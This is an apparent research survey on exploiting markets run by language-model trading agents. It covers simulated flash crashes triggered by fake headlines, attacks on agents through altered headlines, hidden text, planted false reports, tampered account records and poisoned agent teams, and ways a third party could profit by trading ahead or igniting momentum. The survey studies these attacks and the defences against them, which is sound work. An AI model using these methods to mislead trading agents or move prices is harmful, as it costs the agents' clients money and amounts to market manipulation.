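A fault in GPT-5.4's opening offers may be easier to exploit. When the other side had made the first offer, GPT-5.4 agents almost always opened at their own private limit, which left them no profit. An outsider with a unit to sell could ask $3.50 and wait. If the first buyer's limit is $3.00, it will probably bid $3.00, and the outsider can sell to it for $1 more than the competitive price. The evidence comes from only ten runs. GPT-5.4-mini partly reversed the pattern, so the outsider would need to know which model it faced.

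Overpriced shares offer larger and safer profits. Suppose a share trades at 22 units with ten dividends to come, and the outsider borrows one and sells it. It must pay each dividend to the lender and buy the share back for 14 at the end. On average, these payments are worth 14 units today, so it expects to make 8. Even if every dividend is the maximum of 1.0, the payments are worth only 16.3 today, so it makes at least 5.7. At a price of 17, the guaranteed profit would be only about 0.7.

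This guarantee exists here because the experimenter, unlike issuers of ordinary shares, limits the dividends and promises a fixed final payment. A shared error about an event contract never offers such a guarantee. Ouyang and Sui also banned selling borrowed shares, so an outsider would have needed to own shares to sell them.

The agents' extrapolation would help an outsider predict their orders. The outsider could buy early in a rise, wait for the agents to forecast further rises, and sell to them before the price fell. The imbalance of orders would also help somewhat in predicting rises, because prices tended to rise after periods with more bids than offers. Twenty extra bids were associated with a rise of about 0.2 to 0.4 units in the next period. But an outsider would need to see unfilled orders to use this signal, and the agents themselves saw only prices and volumes.

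The mixed markets came closest to exploitation. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini began by forecasting 60, but this earned little, so it switched to predicting the other agents' forecasts. It averaged 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and its presence made the bubbles shorter and sharper. But the points were rewards for accurate forecasts, so Gemini did not take them from the Qwen agents.

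In Henning and colleagues' mixed market, where gains came from trading, the differences were small. Mistral's agents finished with 690 units on average and Grok-2's with 669. An agent that never traded would have finished with about 674 on average. Neither model's agents were looking for a particular fault in the other traders, so an agent that was might have done better.

### High prices without collusion

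Researchers sometimes treat prices above the competitive level as evidence that sellers colluded, as Struski and colleagues note of Agrawal and colleagues' metals market. This assumes that sellers would have reached the competitive price if they had not colluded. Struski and colleagues' agents could not message one another, yet their average price was above the competitive price of $2.00 in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and round. With GPT-5.4, the average was below $2.00 in three of the five rounds, which by the same reasoning would suggest that buyers colluded.

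Repeated one-cent price cuts are also ambiguous. Agents in the double auction changed their prices by one cent whether they were buying or selling, so such cuts may not mean that sellers are trying to avoid a price war.

Another problem with the metals market is that $90 is not its only competitive price. Every seller would accept as little as $80 and every buyer would pay up to $100, so if each trades one lot, supply equals demand at any price in between. An average slightly above $90 is weak evidence of collusion. Comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Prices were about $10 higher after the chief executive's threat than after the warning about a regulator, and a general failure to converge would not explain that gap. It shows that the sellers responded to their instructions, though each could have done so without agreeing with the others.

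## Simulations of crowding and crashes

Markets in which a language model makes every trade rarely have more than a few dozen agents, because each decision requires a call to the model. To study larger crowds, researchers measure how a few agents decide and convert those decisions into probabilities. They then simulate a population that trades according to those probabilities, adding agents until the price crashes. The result depends on both the measured decisions and the researchers' assumption about how far a sale moves the price.

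### How many agents make a crash

Wang and Saxena showed each of their three models 108 snapshots of a stock and asked for one order per snapshot. The agent held 300 shares, which it had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots included the fake headline, an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold on the headline every time and Luna in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. When only the price had fallen, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% drop if its position was losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares.

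The simulated stock is worth $100 and trades for an hour. Sales lower the price, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. A steady sale of 200 shares a second lowers the price by about $2.50, because at that price value traders buy shares as fast as they are sold.

In this market, the speed of selling affects the price more than the amount sold. A population of 400 agents owns 120,000 shares. When a sell programme sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. After the headline, the agents sold most of their shares within four minutes, each in a single order, and the price fell by about 9.6%.

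Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. These agents all decided once every four minutes. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, though it still crashed in 97% of runs with 600.

DeepSeek agents could also deepen a crash that began elsewhere. A sell-off the size of the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents. The sell-off results are less certain than those for the headline, because each probability of selling is based on nine answers. When the researchers resampled the answers, the share of runs in which the ten-minute sell programme crashed a market of 800 Gemini agents ranged from 0% to 100%.

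To check the shortcut of using measured probabilities, they also had Luna itself make every decision for 200 agents in the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same number as with the probabilities.

### How far a sale moves the price

These thresholds apply to a thinly traded stock. With 200 agents, halving the assumed price impact cut the share of runs that crashed from 93% to 13%, and doubling the value traders' demand cut it to zero. With 400 agents, the market still crashed every time. The number of agents needed to cause a crash grew roughly in proportion to the depth of the market, so a market five times as deep crashed with 1,500 agents. This is only 1% of the 150,000 agentic accounts that Robinhood has reported, but all 1,500 would have to own the same stock and act on the same headline.

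Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, models a whole stock market in which agents manage portfolios for clients, and assumes a different law:

price change = Y × daily volatility × √F

Here F is the net selling that other investors have not yet absorbed, measured in days of normal trading volume, and Y is 1 in the baseline. If volatility is 2% a day, unabsorbed sales of a quarter of a day's volume lower the price by 1%, and four times as much lowers it by 2%. New buyers absorb 5% of F each day.

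Kohli measures the tail loss. The agents' own trades cause a larger fall than this in only 1% of five-day periods. With agents holding 5% of the market, the tail loss was about 0.9% at Y = 0.5, 1.9% at Y = 1 and 3.1% at Y = 1.5, so the estimate is almost proportional to Y, which is an assumed number. In a variant where liquidity providers withdrew more sharply under stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely.

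### From a view to a forced sale

Kohli's agents are not language models. They follow rules, and Kohli set the correlations between their views using measurements of real models. A day in the simulation has four steps:

1. **Forming a view.** Each agent estimates the returns of 20 stocks. Apart from a shared tendency to extrapolate recent returns, 29% of the variance in these estimates is common to all agents, 31% is common to agents on one provider's models, and 40% is specific to the client.
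2. **Choosing a portfolio.** The agent moves money towards the stocks it likes, but only when the client talks to it. The chance of this is 10% after a quiet day and 40% after a market move of two standard deviations.
3. **Checking risk.** This happens every day, whether or not the client calls. Half of the agents have a volatility target. A client with 60% in shares has a target of 12% a year, so if the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 18%, the agent cuts the shares to 40%. Three in ten agents have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's shares after a 15% loss.
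4. **Trading.** The agent makes the whole adjustment at once. Its sales lower prices and raise measured volatility, which can trigger more sales the next day.

Because the agents' views are partly shared, the agents in the baseline are equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. One provider serves 80.5% of clients, its share of worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, so two randomly chosen agents share a provider 66% of the time. The average correlation between their views is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49, where the 0.48 comes from the variance floor in Ross and colleagues' panel. Spreading the clients over a very large number of equal providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to 3.5.

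The multiplier describes what forced selling adds to an initial fall. If every 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further κ%, a fall of Δ grows to

Δ / (1 − κ)

At κ = 0.5, a 4% fall leads to further falls of 2%, 1% and so on, for a total fall of 8%, while at κ = 1 the falls never stop. κ is proportional to the agents' share of the market, so if agents holding 10% produced a κ of 0.2, the same kind of agents holding 50% would produce a κ of 1.

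This formula assumes that price impact is linear. Under the square-root law, each further sale moves the price less, and the cascade dies out. Even when impact is linear and every agent has a selling rule, Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06, which turns a 4% fall into about 4.3%. Most of the damage in this model therefore seems to come from the agents' first simultaneous sales rather than the chain reaction.

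The simulated stock returns are reshuffled blocks of daily returns from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents replace their portfolios about once a year, somewhat faster than real households. Nobody knows how much of the market such agents hold, so Kohli tried shares from 1% to 15%. The tail loss was 0.6% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.4% when they held 5%, and 2.2% when they held 15%. The 1.4% and the earlier 1.9% come from different sets of runs of what appears to be the same baseline, so the gap between them shows how much the results vary by chance. Overall volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would not notice the agents.

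The agents did the most harm in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents holding 10% of the market, the total fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of the slower decline of 2008, the fall was 1.5 points shallower, because the agents had sold early and bought again before the bottom.

### Crowding without a market-wide sale

Similarity between models is a plausible cause of market instability. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) studies how markets can become unstable when agents represent them in similar ways, and *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) treats herding by algorithms as one of three sources of risk. In Kohli's model, however, market-wide tail losses do not rise when more clients use the same provider. An agent that starts to favor one stock sells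 others to buy it, so a shared view changes the stocks' relative prices without much net selling. The risk check does cause net selling, but it works the same way whichever model the agent runs on.

Kohli concludes that concentration on a few models drives crowding in individual stocks instead, but the evidence for this is weaker. When agents acted more strongly on their views, large moves in individual stocks grew by about a quarter, from 3.9% to 4.85%, but this test changed the strength of the views, not the number of providers. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the moves of stocks relative to the index by only 5% with strong views, and by an insignificant 1% in the baseline. The assumptions imply a small effect, because ten equal providers reduce the standard deviation of the crowd's average view by about a fifth, and the square-root law halves the effect on prices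 to about a tenth.

Diversity among providers limits the damage when false information reaches only one provider's agents. Kohli simulated false information that made some agents too pessimistic for five days. If the agents belonged to a provider with 80% of the clients, the market fell by a further 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for a provider with 10%. If the false information reached every provider's agents, the fall was about 1.2% under either market structure.

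### Remedies and their costs

Kohli compared remedies in simulations with the same clients and stock returns. The cost to clients is the change in the guaranteed yearly return they would value as much as their risky one.

| Change | Effect on tail loss | Effect on clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | None (± 5%) | None measurable |
| Strong random noise in every agent's views | +12% | −2.3% a year |
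| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.4% a year |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% | None measurable |
| Cap on the agents' daily trading, loosest to tightest | −27% to −59% | None measurable |
| Five-day trades, different settings and a medium cap together | −63% | +0.4% a year |

The tightest cap applied on 54% of days, so it restricted much ordinary trading. When combined with the other two changes, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days, because those changes had already spread out the sales. The combination reduced tail losses by 59% to 70% under every alternative assumption Kohli tried, but its cost is much less certain. When every agent had a selling rule, the estimated effect on clients was −1.0% a year, give or take 1.9%, so the cost could be substantial.

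The best remedy depends on the rule that triggers the sale. Varying the settings reduced tail losses by 65% when every agent had a volatility target, but by an insignificant 8% when every agent had a drawdown rule. Drawdown rules already trigger at different times, because clients hold different amounts of shares. Spreading out the large sales of agents with drawdown rules helped more, reducing tail losses by 34%.

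Wang and Saxena tested controls that act within minutes. The table gives the deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | Fake headline | Crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Software freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Each agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
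| Agents ignore a headline until a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The loss limit works because it stops the agent from trading. An ordinary stop-loss order instead sells the position at a 3% loss. This can protect a single client, but when many agents had such orders, each sale pushed others past their own limits. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, which could ruin many clients.

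Confirmation by a second source is also fragile. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. A model that resists a known hoax may still fall for a new one. In 2013, hackers moved markets with a false tweet from the Associated Press's account. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when it read the original tweet, and often named the hoax in its reply. It sold in 96% of cases when the tweet said "the President" instead of "Barack Obama".

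US exchanges already pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% above and below its average over the last five minutes. In the simulation, this pause never began after the headline, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. The software freeze worked better, but in an hour without any shock it still halted 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average.

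### Runs on a fund

Investors may also withdraw from a fund together because each expects the others to. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper of the European Central Bank, tested whether AI agents do this. Their fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can act. An investor who withdraws gets $1, and one who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

dollars, where W is the number who withdraw and θ measures the health of the fund's investments. The 1.25 is there because the fund must sell $1.25 of assets to raise $1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody withdraws, $1 if 20 others do and 79 cents if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay if most others stay and withdraw if most others withdraw. This is the case for θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range, withdrawing is always better, and above it, staying is.

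The first group of agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. After 500,000 practice rounds, all 30 withdrew when θ was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was higher. The second group was 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. Within the disputed range, some copies predicted that the others would stay and stayed too, while others withdrew as a precaution against the worst outcome. Outside the range, they all made the same choice.

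Anand and colleagues then made the fund riskier without changing its average return. It paid the full return with probability θ and otherwise defaulted, paying nothing to those who stayed. DeepSeek's choices hardly changed, but the Q-learning agents now withdrew even at some values of θ where staying was always better on average. They did so because they learn from each payout, and a run of defaults can make staying look worse than it is. At θ = 0.8, staying pays $1.60 on average if everyone stays. Each default cuts an agent's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it from $1.60 to 94 cents. The agent then prefers the certain $1 from withdrawing and seldom tries staying again, so it doesn't discover its mistake.

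The copies of DeepSeek became more predictable when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ. They all reasoned that the others would withdraw below some cut-off, and their withdrawals closely followed the theoretical prediction. Fewer copies withdrew when the researchers described the same game without mentioning a fund or investors.

The experiment suggests that copies of one model act together less when two choices are defensible than when the evidence points one way, as the fake headline did. It used only one language model, with three rounds of answers, so it can't show that language models in general are less prone to runs.

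### Who could profit from a forced sale

A crash can happen without anyone exploiting the agents, but others can profit from the agents' losses. After the fake headline, the owners of 400 agents were 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares, a loss of about $620,000. The company's value had barely changed, so whoever bought the shares cheaply could profit. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker could borrow and sell shares before planting the headline, then buy them back at the lower price.

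True news can create the same opportunity. When the stock's value fell by 8%, to $92, the agents' sales pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Someone who bought at the bottom and waited would have made about $9 to $10 a share. This profit comes from a shared error, because it would disappear if the agents stopped selling once the price reached $92.

A sale under a volatility target need not involve any error about value, since the client may simply want less risk, but it is still predictable. Suppose volatility is 2% a day, and a trader knows that agents are about to sell a quarter of a day's volume. Under the square-root law, the agents would sell at an average of 0.67% below the starting price. If the trader first sells the same amount short, the trader gets that average price and the agents get 1.22% below the starting price. The trader then buys the shares back at the agents'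 average price and makes 0.55% before fees, and the agents' clients lose the same amount. If the agents don't sell, the trader loses the fees and may lose more if the price rises.

Buyers also gain in the fund run if the assets keep their value. To pay 20 investors $1 each, the fund sells $25 of assets for $20, which gives the buyer a $5 profit. The game has no outside buyer, so it counts this $5 only as a cost to the fund.

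None of these models includes a trader who anticipates the agents' sales. The value traders in the crash experiment buy cheap shares, but by a fixed formula, and Wang and Saxena do not report what they earn. Kohli acknowledges that traders who expected the sales could make the falls smaller by buying, or could sell before the agents do. Leaving such traders out also affects the test of remedies. Spreading a sale over five days lowers its impact in the model, but it would give a watchful trader more time to notice the sale and sell before it is finished. Varying the agents' risk settings does not have this drawback, since it makes the timing of the sales harder to predict.

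## Experiments in which someone tries to profit

A third party that misleads a trading agent can cost the agent's principal a lot without earning anything. Suppose the third party plants a false story about a company, and an agent that reads it sells 100 shares at the market price of $100. If the stock then rises to $110, the principal has missed a gain of $1,000. If the sale was too small to move the price, the third party gained nothing from the deception, because it could have bought 100 shares at $100 anyway. If the sale instead pushes the price down and the third party buys all 100 shares at an average of $98, it gains $200 from the deception and the principal misses a gain of $1,200.

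The third party's gain depends on how far the agent's order moves the price and how much of the order the third party takes. The principal's loss also depends on how the stock's price changes afterwards, so a deceived principal can end up richer. An agent tricked into buying 100 shares at $102 each when they were worth $100 has overpaid by $200. If the stock then rises to $110, its principal is still $800 better off than if the agent had done nothing. Bargaining over a bike is simpler because every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer.

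Studies of attacks on trading agents usually replay historical prices. The agent's orders cannot change these prices, so nobody can profit from moving them. The studies therefore measure the loss to the agent's principal but not the attacker's gain, which has to be estimated.

### One day of altered headlines

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured only the victim's loss. Their trading system combined price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines, and they ran it with ten language models. The system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks over 14 months. With FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% when it ignored the news.

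In each trial, the researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in ways that a human reader would not notice. One kind of change stopped the model from recognising the company's name. The other added hidden text that made the news seem bad. With FinBERT, the name changes lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden text lowered it by 3.2. In the worst case, altering the headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points, or about $177,000. This appears in the paper's abstract as a fall in annual returns, but the figures are for the whole 14 months.

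The worst loss is larger than the 11.3 points that reading the news added over the entire period. One day can matter this much because a different trade changes how much money the system has for later ones, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how prices happen to move afterwards. Disguising Nvidia's name a day later than in the worst case raised the return by 4.6 points. An attacker could not have known in advance which result to expect. The study has no comparison in which the system changes one decision at random, so it's unclear how much of the average loss comes from misreading the news.

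The attacker in this experiment tries only to reduce the system's returns, and nobody trades against the system. A rival trader would probably have gained little by doing so, because a $1 million portfolio spread over ten of the most heavily traded US stocks hardly moves their prices.

The attack's success depends partly on the model. When the researchers disguised company names with unusual letters, OpenAI's o3 still matched 88% of headlines to the right company, GPT-5 matched 50% and FinBERT less than 1%. The attack changed returns by an average of 0.5 points, up or down, with o3 and 4.5 points with FinBERT. Every copy of FinBERT would share this weakness. The software around the model also matters, since a small piece of software that restored the ordinary letters defeated this version of the attack every time. Rizvani and colleagues also found that three of four popular programs for collecting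 web pages pass on hidden text, so two firms that use different models but the same program could both be exposed.

### False reports in plain sight

A false report can mislead a trading agent even when it isn't hidden. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) wrote short, ordinary-looking false reports about events such as an executive's arrest. They gave these to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini that traded 15 US stocks and was instructed to follow price trends. They mainly measured how often the attack changed the agent's order.

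False information changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed only 14%. The researchers explain that the agent's instructions tell it to act on news, so it can follow them perfectly and still act on a false report. Two of the false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. One of these lost all its effect when the researchers removed certain marks of credibility but left the claim unchanged, which suggests that the agent responded more to the style of a news report than to its content.

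Mixing a false report in with as many as 240 other headlines did not weaken its effect on the agent. The other headlines were general market news, so the test does not show what would happen if the agent also read a true report that contradicted the false one.

Several models have this fault. When the researchers presented false reports as ordinary headlines, they changed 46% of decisions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% by GPT-4o-mini, 70% by GPT-4.1-mini and 72% by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The reports were the ones that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so a random selection would probably have changed fewer decisions. Claude ignored every report that the researchers labelled as adversarial. Developers have since released stronger models, but greater ability may not help much, because an agent can only tell a well-written false report from a true one by checking another source.

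How each copy of a model reacts still depends on its situation and settings. Fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In a separate test on five stocks, false reports changed 70% of decisions when the agent had an aggressive trading setting and 28% when it had a conservative one. The same false report may therefore change the decisions of some customers' agents but not others, even if they all run on one model.

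### Victims that made money

An attack that changes many decisions does not necessarily cost the victim money. Wang and Saxena also ran their agent for two months on historical prices of six stocks, with $10,000 of its own and up to $10,000 borrowed. Repeated false reports that pushed the agent to buy left it $1,309 richer on average than without them. Five of the six accounts gained, because those stocks rose. Most of the average gain came from the chip maker Micron, where the agent gained $4,904, while on Apple it lost $698. The deceived agent also took more risk, and the largest fall in its account's value was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average.

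Reports that pushed the agent to sell cost it an average of $309. A single false report made little difference in either direction.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found a similar mismatch in a team of agents. Analysts read the news, researchers debated it, a trader proposed an order, and a risk manager made the final decision. The researchers attacked one role at a time on data from the first quarter of 2026, then calculated how much each changed decision would have altered a $100,000 portfolio:

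| Attack | Decisions changed | Average effect per attempt | Median effect when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the risk manager's controls | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Turning one researcher into a one-sided advocate | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in social media posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Reversing the trader's goal | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

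The median is often zero because the portfolio could not sell borrowed shares. If it held no Apple shares, changing "hold" to "sell" had no effect. The average gain from reversing the trader's goal came from a few days with large price moves, while a typical success lost money. Na and colleagues conclude that the share of decisions changed is a poor guide to financial harm. It is an even poorer guide to a third party's profit, which the study did not measure.

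### False records

The largest loss in these experiments came from false records rather than false news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of agent on one month of historical prices for about 100 stocks. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no fees. One kind chose its own steps, while the other always analyzed, decided and then placed an order, in that sequence.

The researchers altered the holdings each agent saw when it checked its account. The first agent always saw that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. The stock rose, and the agent's return went up from 7.8% to 9.8%. The second agent always saw that it held shares, so it kept selling. Because it could sell borrowed shares, it built a growing bet against a rising market, and its return fell from 0.9% to −61%.

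Yan and colleagues conclude that agents with a fixed sequence are especially vulnerable to this kind of tampering. But they made one agent buy and the other sell, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the agent's design from the effect of the false record's direction. In a falling market, the agent made to sell might have been the one to profit.

False news had a milder effect. The agent that chose its own steps returned 11.6% with genuine news, 5.3% when the researchers added false news, and 7.8% with no news at all. The other agent returned 5.8% with false news, but the study does not report a run with genuine news for comparison.

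Yan and colleagues measured the victim's return and risk but not whether anyone profited. Someone able to alter an agent's records could predict its next orders, which would be valuable if the orders were large enough to move the price. Altering the records, unlike posting a false report, requires access to the operator's system.

This fault lies almost entirely in the system around the model. Any model that trusts a false account balance could make the same mistake, so replacing the model would probably not help. The true record of trades was intact in a separate file, and ordinary software could have checked the balance against it before each order.

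### Whether a second agent catches the error

A team of agents might catch an error that a single agent would act on. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, tested this with false social media posts about Apple, using prices from November 2021. In their basic team, one analyst read social media, one read news and one studied the company's finances. A coordinator then combined their reports. The table gives the change in the victim's return when every false post was negative:

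| System, running on GPT-4o-mini | 15% of posts false | 75% of posts false |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Separate coordinators for good and bad news | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators that compare analysts in pairs | +0.1 | −0.8 |

The coordinator's error was smaller than the social media analyst's because the other two analysts were reading genuine information. When 75% of posts were false, the social media analyst's forecasts fell by an average of 1.41 on the study's scale, and the coordinator's fell by 0.59. A simple average of the three analysts' forecasts would have fallen by 0.47 if the other two had not changed theirs, so the coordinator gave the misled analyst slightly more than equal weight.

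The same coordinator made smaller errors worse. When the false posts were randomly positive or negative, the analyst's forecasts shifted by 0.28 and the coordinator's by 0.36. The victim's return rose by about 1 to 2 points in these runs.

Dampening the forecasts did not always reduce the loss. When Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 75% of posts false, the basic team lost 6.1 points and the single agent lost 4.7. The test was narrow, covering one stock over one month, and the researchers acknowledge that a negative campaign could have quite different effects in a falling market.

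#### Votes and debates

Some teams replace the coordinator with a majority vote. If one of three analysts is misled, the other two can outvote it, but only if they agree. Na and colleagues tested this with analysts running on GPT-4.1-mini. False news meant to cause a sale succeeded on 0.7% of the days when the team would not have sold anyway, because the other two analysts almost never voted to sell. False news meant to cause a purchase succeeded on 44.2% of days. At least one of the other two voted to buy on 44.6% of days, so the misled analyst often supplied the second vote needed for a majority. When the researchers misled two analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

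Discussion between agents can also spread an error. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions and 74% of those made after three analysts had debated it. The debate made the analysts appear to agree, and the trader treated this apparent agreement as evidence. When the analysts instead reported separately to another agent, which summarized their reports for the trader, only 9% of decisions changed.

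All three analysts read the same news in both cases, so the better result did not depend on an independent source. The false story reappeared in at least one agent's report in every run. According to Wang and Saxena, the story did less harm in the second arrangement because the summary included doubts about it and the trader declined to act on it.

A second agent is most useful when it has other evidence or makes the first agent's uncertainty clear. If it treats the first agent's conclusion as new evidence, it passes on any error in that conclusion.

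The effect of a team's structure depends on the model. Na and colleagues also tested a team in which analysts revised their reports after reading one another's. With the larger model Qwen3-235B making the final decision, false news caused a sale on 29.0% of days in this team and 16.7% in a team without the revisions. With GPT-4.1, the revisions instead reduced the figure from 5.6% to 1.7%. A firm that changes models therefore can't assume that a team structure that caught errors before will still catch them.

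### What the deception could earn

Wang and Saxena come closest to measuring the third party's profit. In their experiment, each false report that pushed the agent to buy led it to trade about $16,000 of stock. They estimate that an order of this size in a thinly traded stock would cost the agent $5 to $20 by moving the price, and that someone who traded ahead of it could make roughly $10. They could only calculate this profit, because their replay of historical prices included no such trader.

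At $10 an agent, misleading 100 agents would earn $1,000 if the price recovered before each new order arrived. If all the orders arrive together, each agent also pays for the price movement that the others cause. If one order alone costs its principal $10, 100 simultaneous orders would cost $10,000 in total under the square-root law that Kohli used, or $100,000 if the price moves in proportion to the amount traded. Wang and Saxena also expect the total to grow faster than the number of agents when orders cluster.

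The principals pay these totals, but the third party gets only part of them. To take the other side of every order, it would need $1.6 million of stock, and other traders would compete for the same profit. If the third party planted the false report itself, it would also risk prosecution for market manipulation.

The number of agents that react together therefore matters more than how much one agent loses. A shared model helps the third party if it makes the agents misread the same report at the same time. The tests on four models suggest that shared news feeds have a similar effect even when the agents use different models.

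### Pushing the price itself

A third party may not need false information if it knows how agents react to prices. Wang and Saxena's agent follows trends because its instructions tell it to. Suppose many such agents trade a stock worth $50, and every 1,000 shares bought or sold move its price by 1 cent:

| Step | Price afterwards | Average price of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Third party buys 10,000 shares | $50.10 | $50.05 |
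| Agents see the rise and buy 5,000 shares | $50.15 | $50.125 |
| Third party sells its 10,000 shares | $50.05 | $50.10 |
| Agents later sell their 5,000 shares | $50.00 | $50.025 |

The third party makes 5 cents a share, or $500, and the agents lose 10 cents a share, also $500. The two totals are equal because the stock's value never changed and nobody else traded.

In general, the third party's profit is

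λkx²

where x is the number of shares it buys, k is the number that the agents buy for each of those shares, and λ is the price change per share. In the example, λ is $0.00001 and k is 0.5. If the agents ignore the rise, k is zero and the third party only breaks even before fees. If other traders notice that the stock is overpriced and sell 5,000 more shares than the agents buy, k is −0.5 and the third party loses $500. The strategy therefore works only if the trend followers react more strongly than the traders who know the stock's value.

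Momentum ignition means deliberately starting a trend to profit from those who follow it. Wang and Saxena include it among the patterns that existing rules classify as market manipulation, but they did not test it in their experiment.

An instruction to follow trends can cause the same fault in any agent that receives it, whichever model the agent runs on. Removing the instruction might not remove the fault, because the agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets extrapolated price rises without it. A third party trying to profit would still have to learn how quickly a particular group of agents reacts and how much it buys. Testing a copy of the model could help, but the group's total order also depends on how many agents are trading, how much money they have and what they already own.

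## What real markets show so far

The clearest record of sure profits from inconsistent prices comes from Polymarket, where traders made about $40 million this way in roughly a year. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, presented at the AFT conference on financial technology in 2025) studied markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Polymarket records completed trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could work out what each account had paid for related contracts.

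### Polymarket's $40 million

Polymarket groups yes/no questions about one event into a market in which exactly one answer can be "yes". The researchers looked for three kinds of gap:

- On a single question, "yes" and "no" together cost less than $1 or sell for more than $1.
- Within a market, the "yes" prices do not add up to $1. Suppose three candidates cost 45, 35 and 30 cents, or $1.10 in total. A trader can buy "no" on all three for 55, 65 and 70 cents. Two of these contracts must pay, so the trader gets $2 for $1.90.
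- Two related markets contradict each other. Suppose "the Democrat wins the state" costs 48 cents in one market, and all the possible Republican winning margins together cost 45 cents in another. Buying everything costs 93 cents and pays $1 whoever wins.

Logically dependent markets were hard to find. The researchers gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model all 46,360 pairs of political markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US election. It classified 1,576 pairs as logically dependent. Software checks reduced these to 374, and a manual check left only 13. Many of the rejected pairs had a weaker connection, such as that between a swing state's result and the national result. A trader relying on the model's answers would often have mistaken a risky bet for a sure profit, though newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

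Saguillo and colleagues estimated actual profits by grouping each account's trades within a window of about an hour, counting the complete sets of contracts and subtracting their cost.

| What the trader did | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Bought "yes" and "no" on one question for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Sold "yes" and "no" on one question for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Bought "yes" on the outcomes of one market | $11.1 million |
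| Bought "no" on the outcomes of one market | $17.3 million |
| Sold "yes" or "no" on the outcomes of one market | $0.6 million |
| Traded across two related markets | $0.1 million |

The reported total is $39.6 million, slightly less than the sum of the rows. Nearly all of it came from prices that anyone could check by adding them up, and only about $95,000 came from contradictions between markets.

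Some of these profits were less certain than the method implies. Traders could leave out very unlikely outcomes, and the researchers filled in the missing prices. A trader who skipped a candidate with a 1% chance would lose the whole stake if that candidate won. The method also counts only complete sets, so it leaves out losses from attempts in which only one order went through.

The hour-long window can also make a price change look like an inconsistency. Suppose a trader buys "yes" on a football team at 40 cents, the team scores, and the trader then buys "no" at 50 cents. This counts as a sure profit of 10 cents, but the prices may have been consistent at every moment. Polymarket matches a 60-cent bid for "yes" with a 40-cent bid for "no", which should quickly close most gaps on a single question. Part of the $10.6 million in the first two rows may therefore have come from price changes.

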